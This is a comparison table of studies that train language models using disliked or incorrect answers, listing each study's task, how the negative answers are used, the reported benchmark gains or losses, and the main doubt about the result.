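| Study and task | Use of the disliked answers | Gain or loss | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics | Penalise fresh samples, with no liked answers | On MATH, +1.6 with one attempt and +5.7 with 256 | Only Qwen models, and long runs got worse |
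| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | Penalise alongside liked answers | +3.4 at 7 billion parameters, +6.4 at 32 billion | The liked-only run may have had less text |
| Setlur and colleagues, mathematics | Penalise up to the first bad step | Equivalent to eight times the data | Finding the step takes extra sampling |
| Mu and colleagues, mathematics | Penalise every token of fixed wrong answers | -0.6 and -1.8 before reinforcement learning | The penalty had a tiny weight |
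| Cai and colleagues, code | Penalise with DPO (14-billion-parameter model) | +1.7 with a smaller model's failures, -2.7 with its own | Much of the gain didn't depend on the failures matching the prompt |
| Luo and colleagues, mathematics | Label with written reviews, offline stage | -1.6 | Small compared with the variation between runs |
| Hamdan and Yuret, multiple-choice science | Imitate in a second adapter, then subtract its scores | +14.9 | The method can't easily write text |
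| Tian and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Imitate without a label | +12.0 on general reasoning, -0.6 in mathematics | Misgraded answers and unmatched problems |
| Tian and colleagues, trained on MMLU | Imitate without a label | +2.0 in mathematics, -2.4 on general reasoning | Unmatched problems |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | Imitate without a label | -16 to -20 | No test outside the training task |
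| Di and colleagues, mathematics | Imitate after reinforcement learning | -0.3 to -1.8 compared with no further training | No run on right answers |
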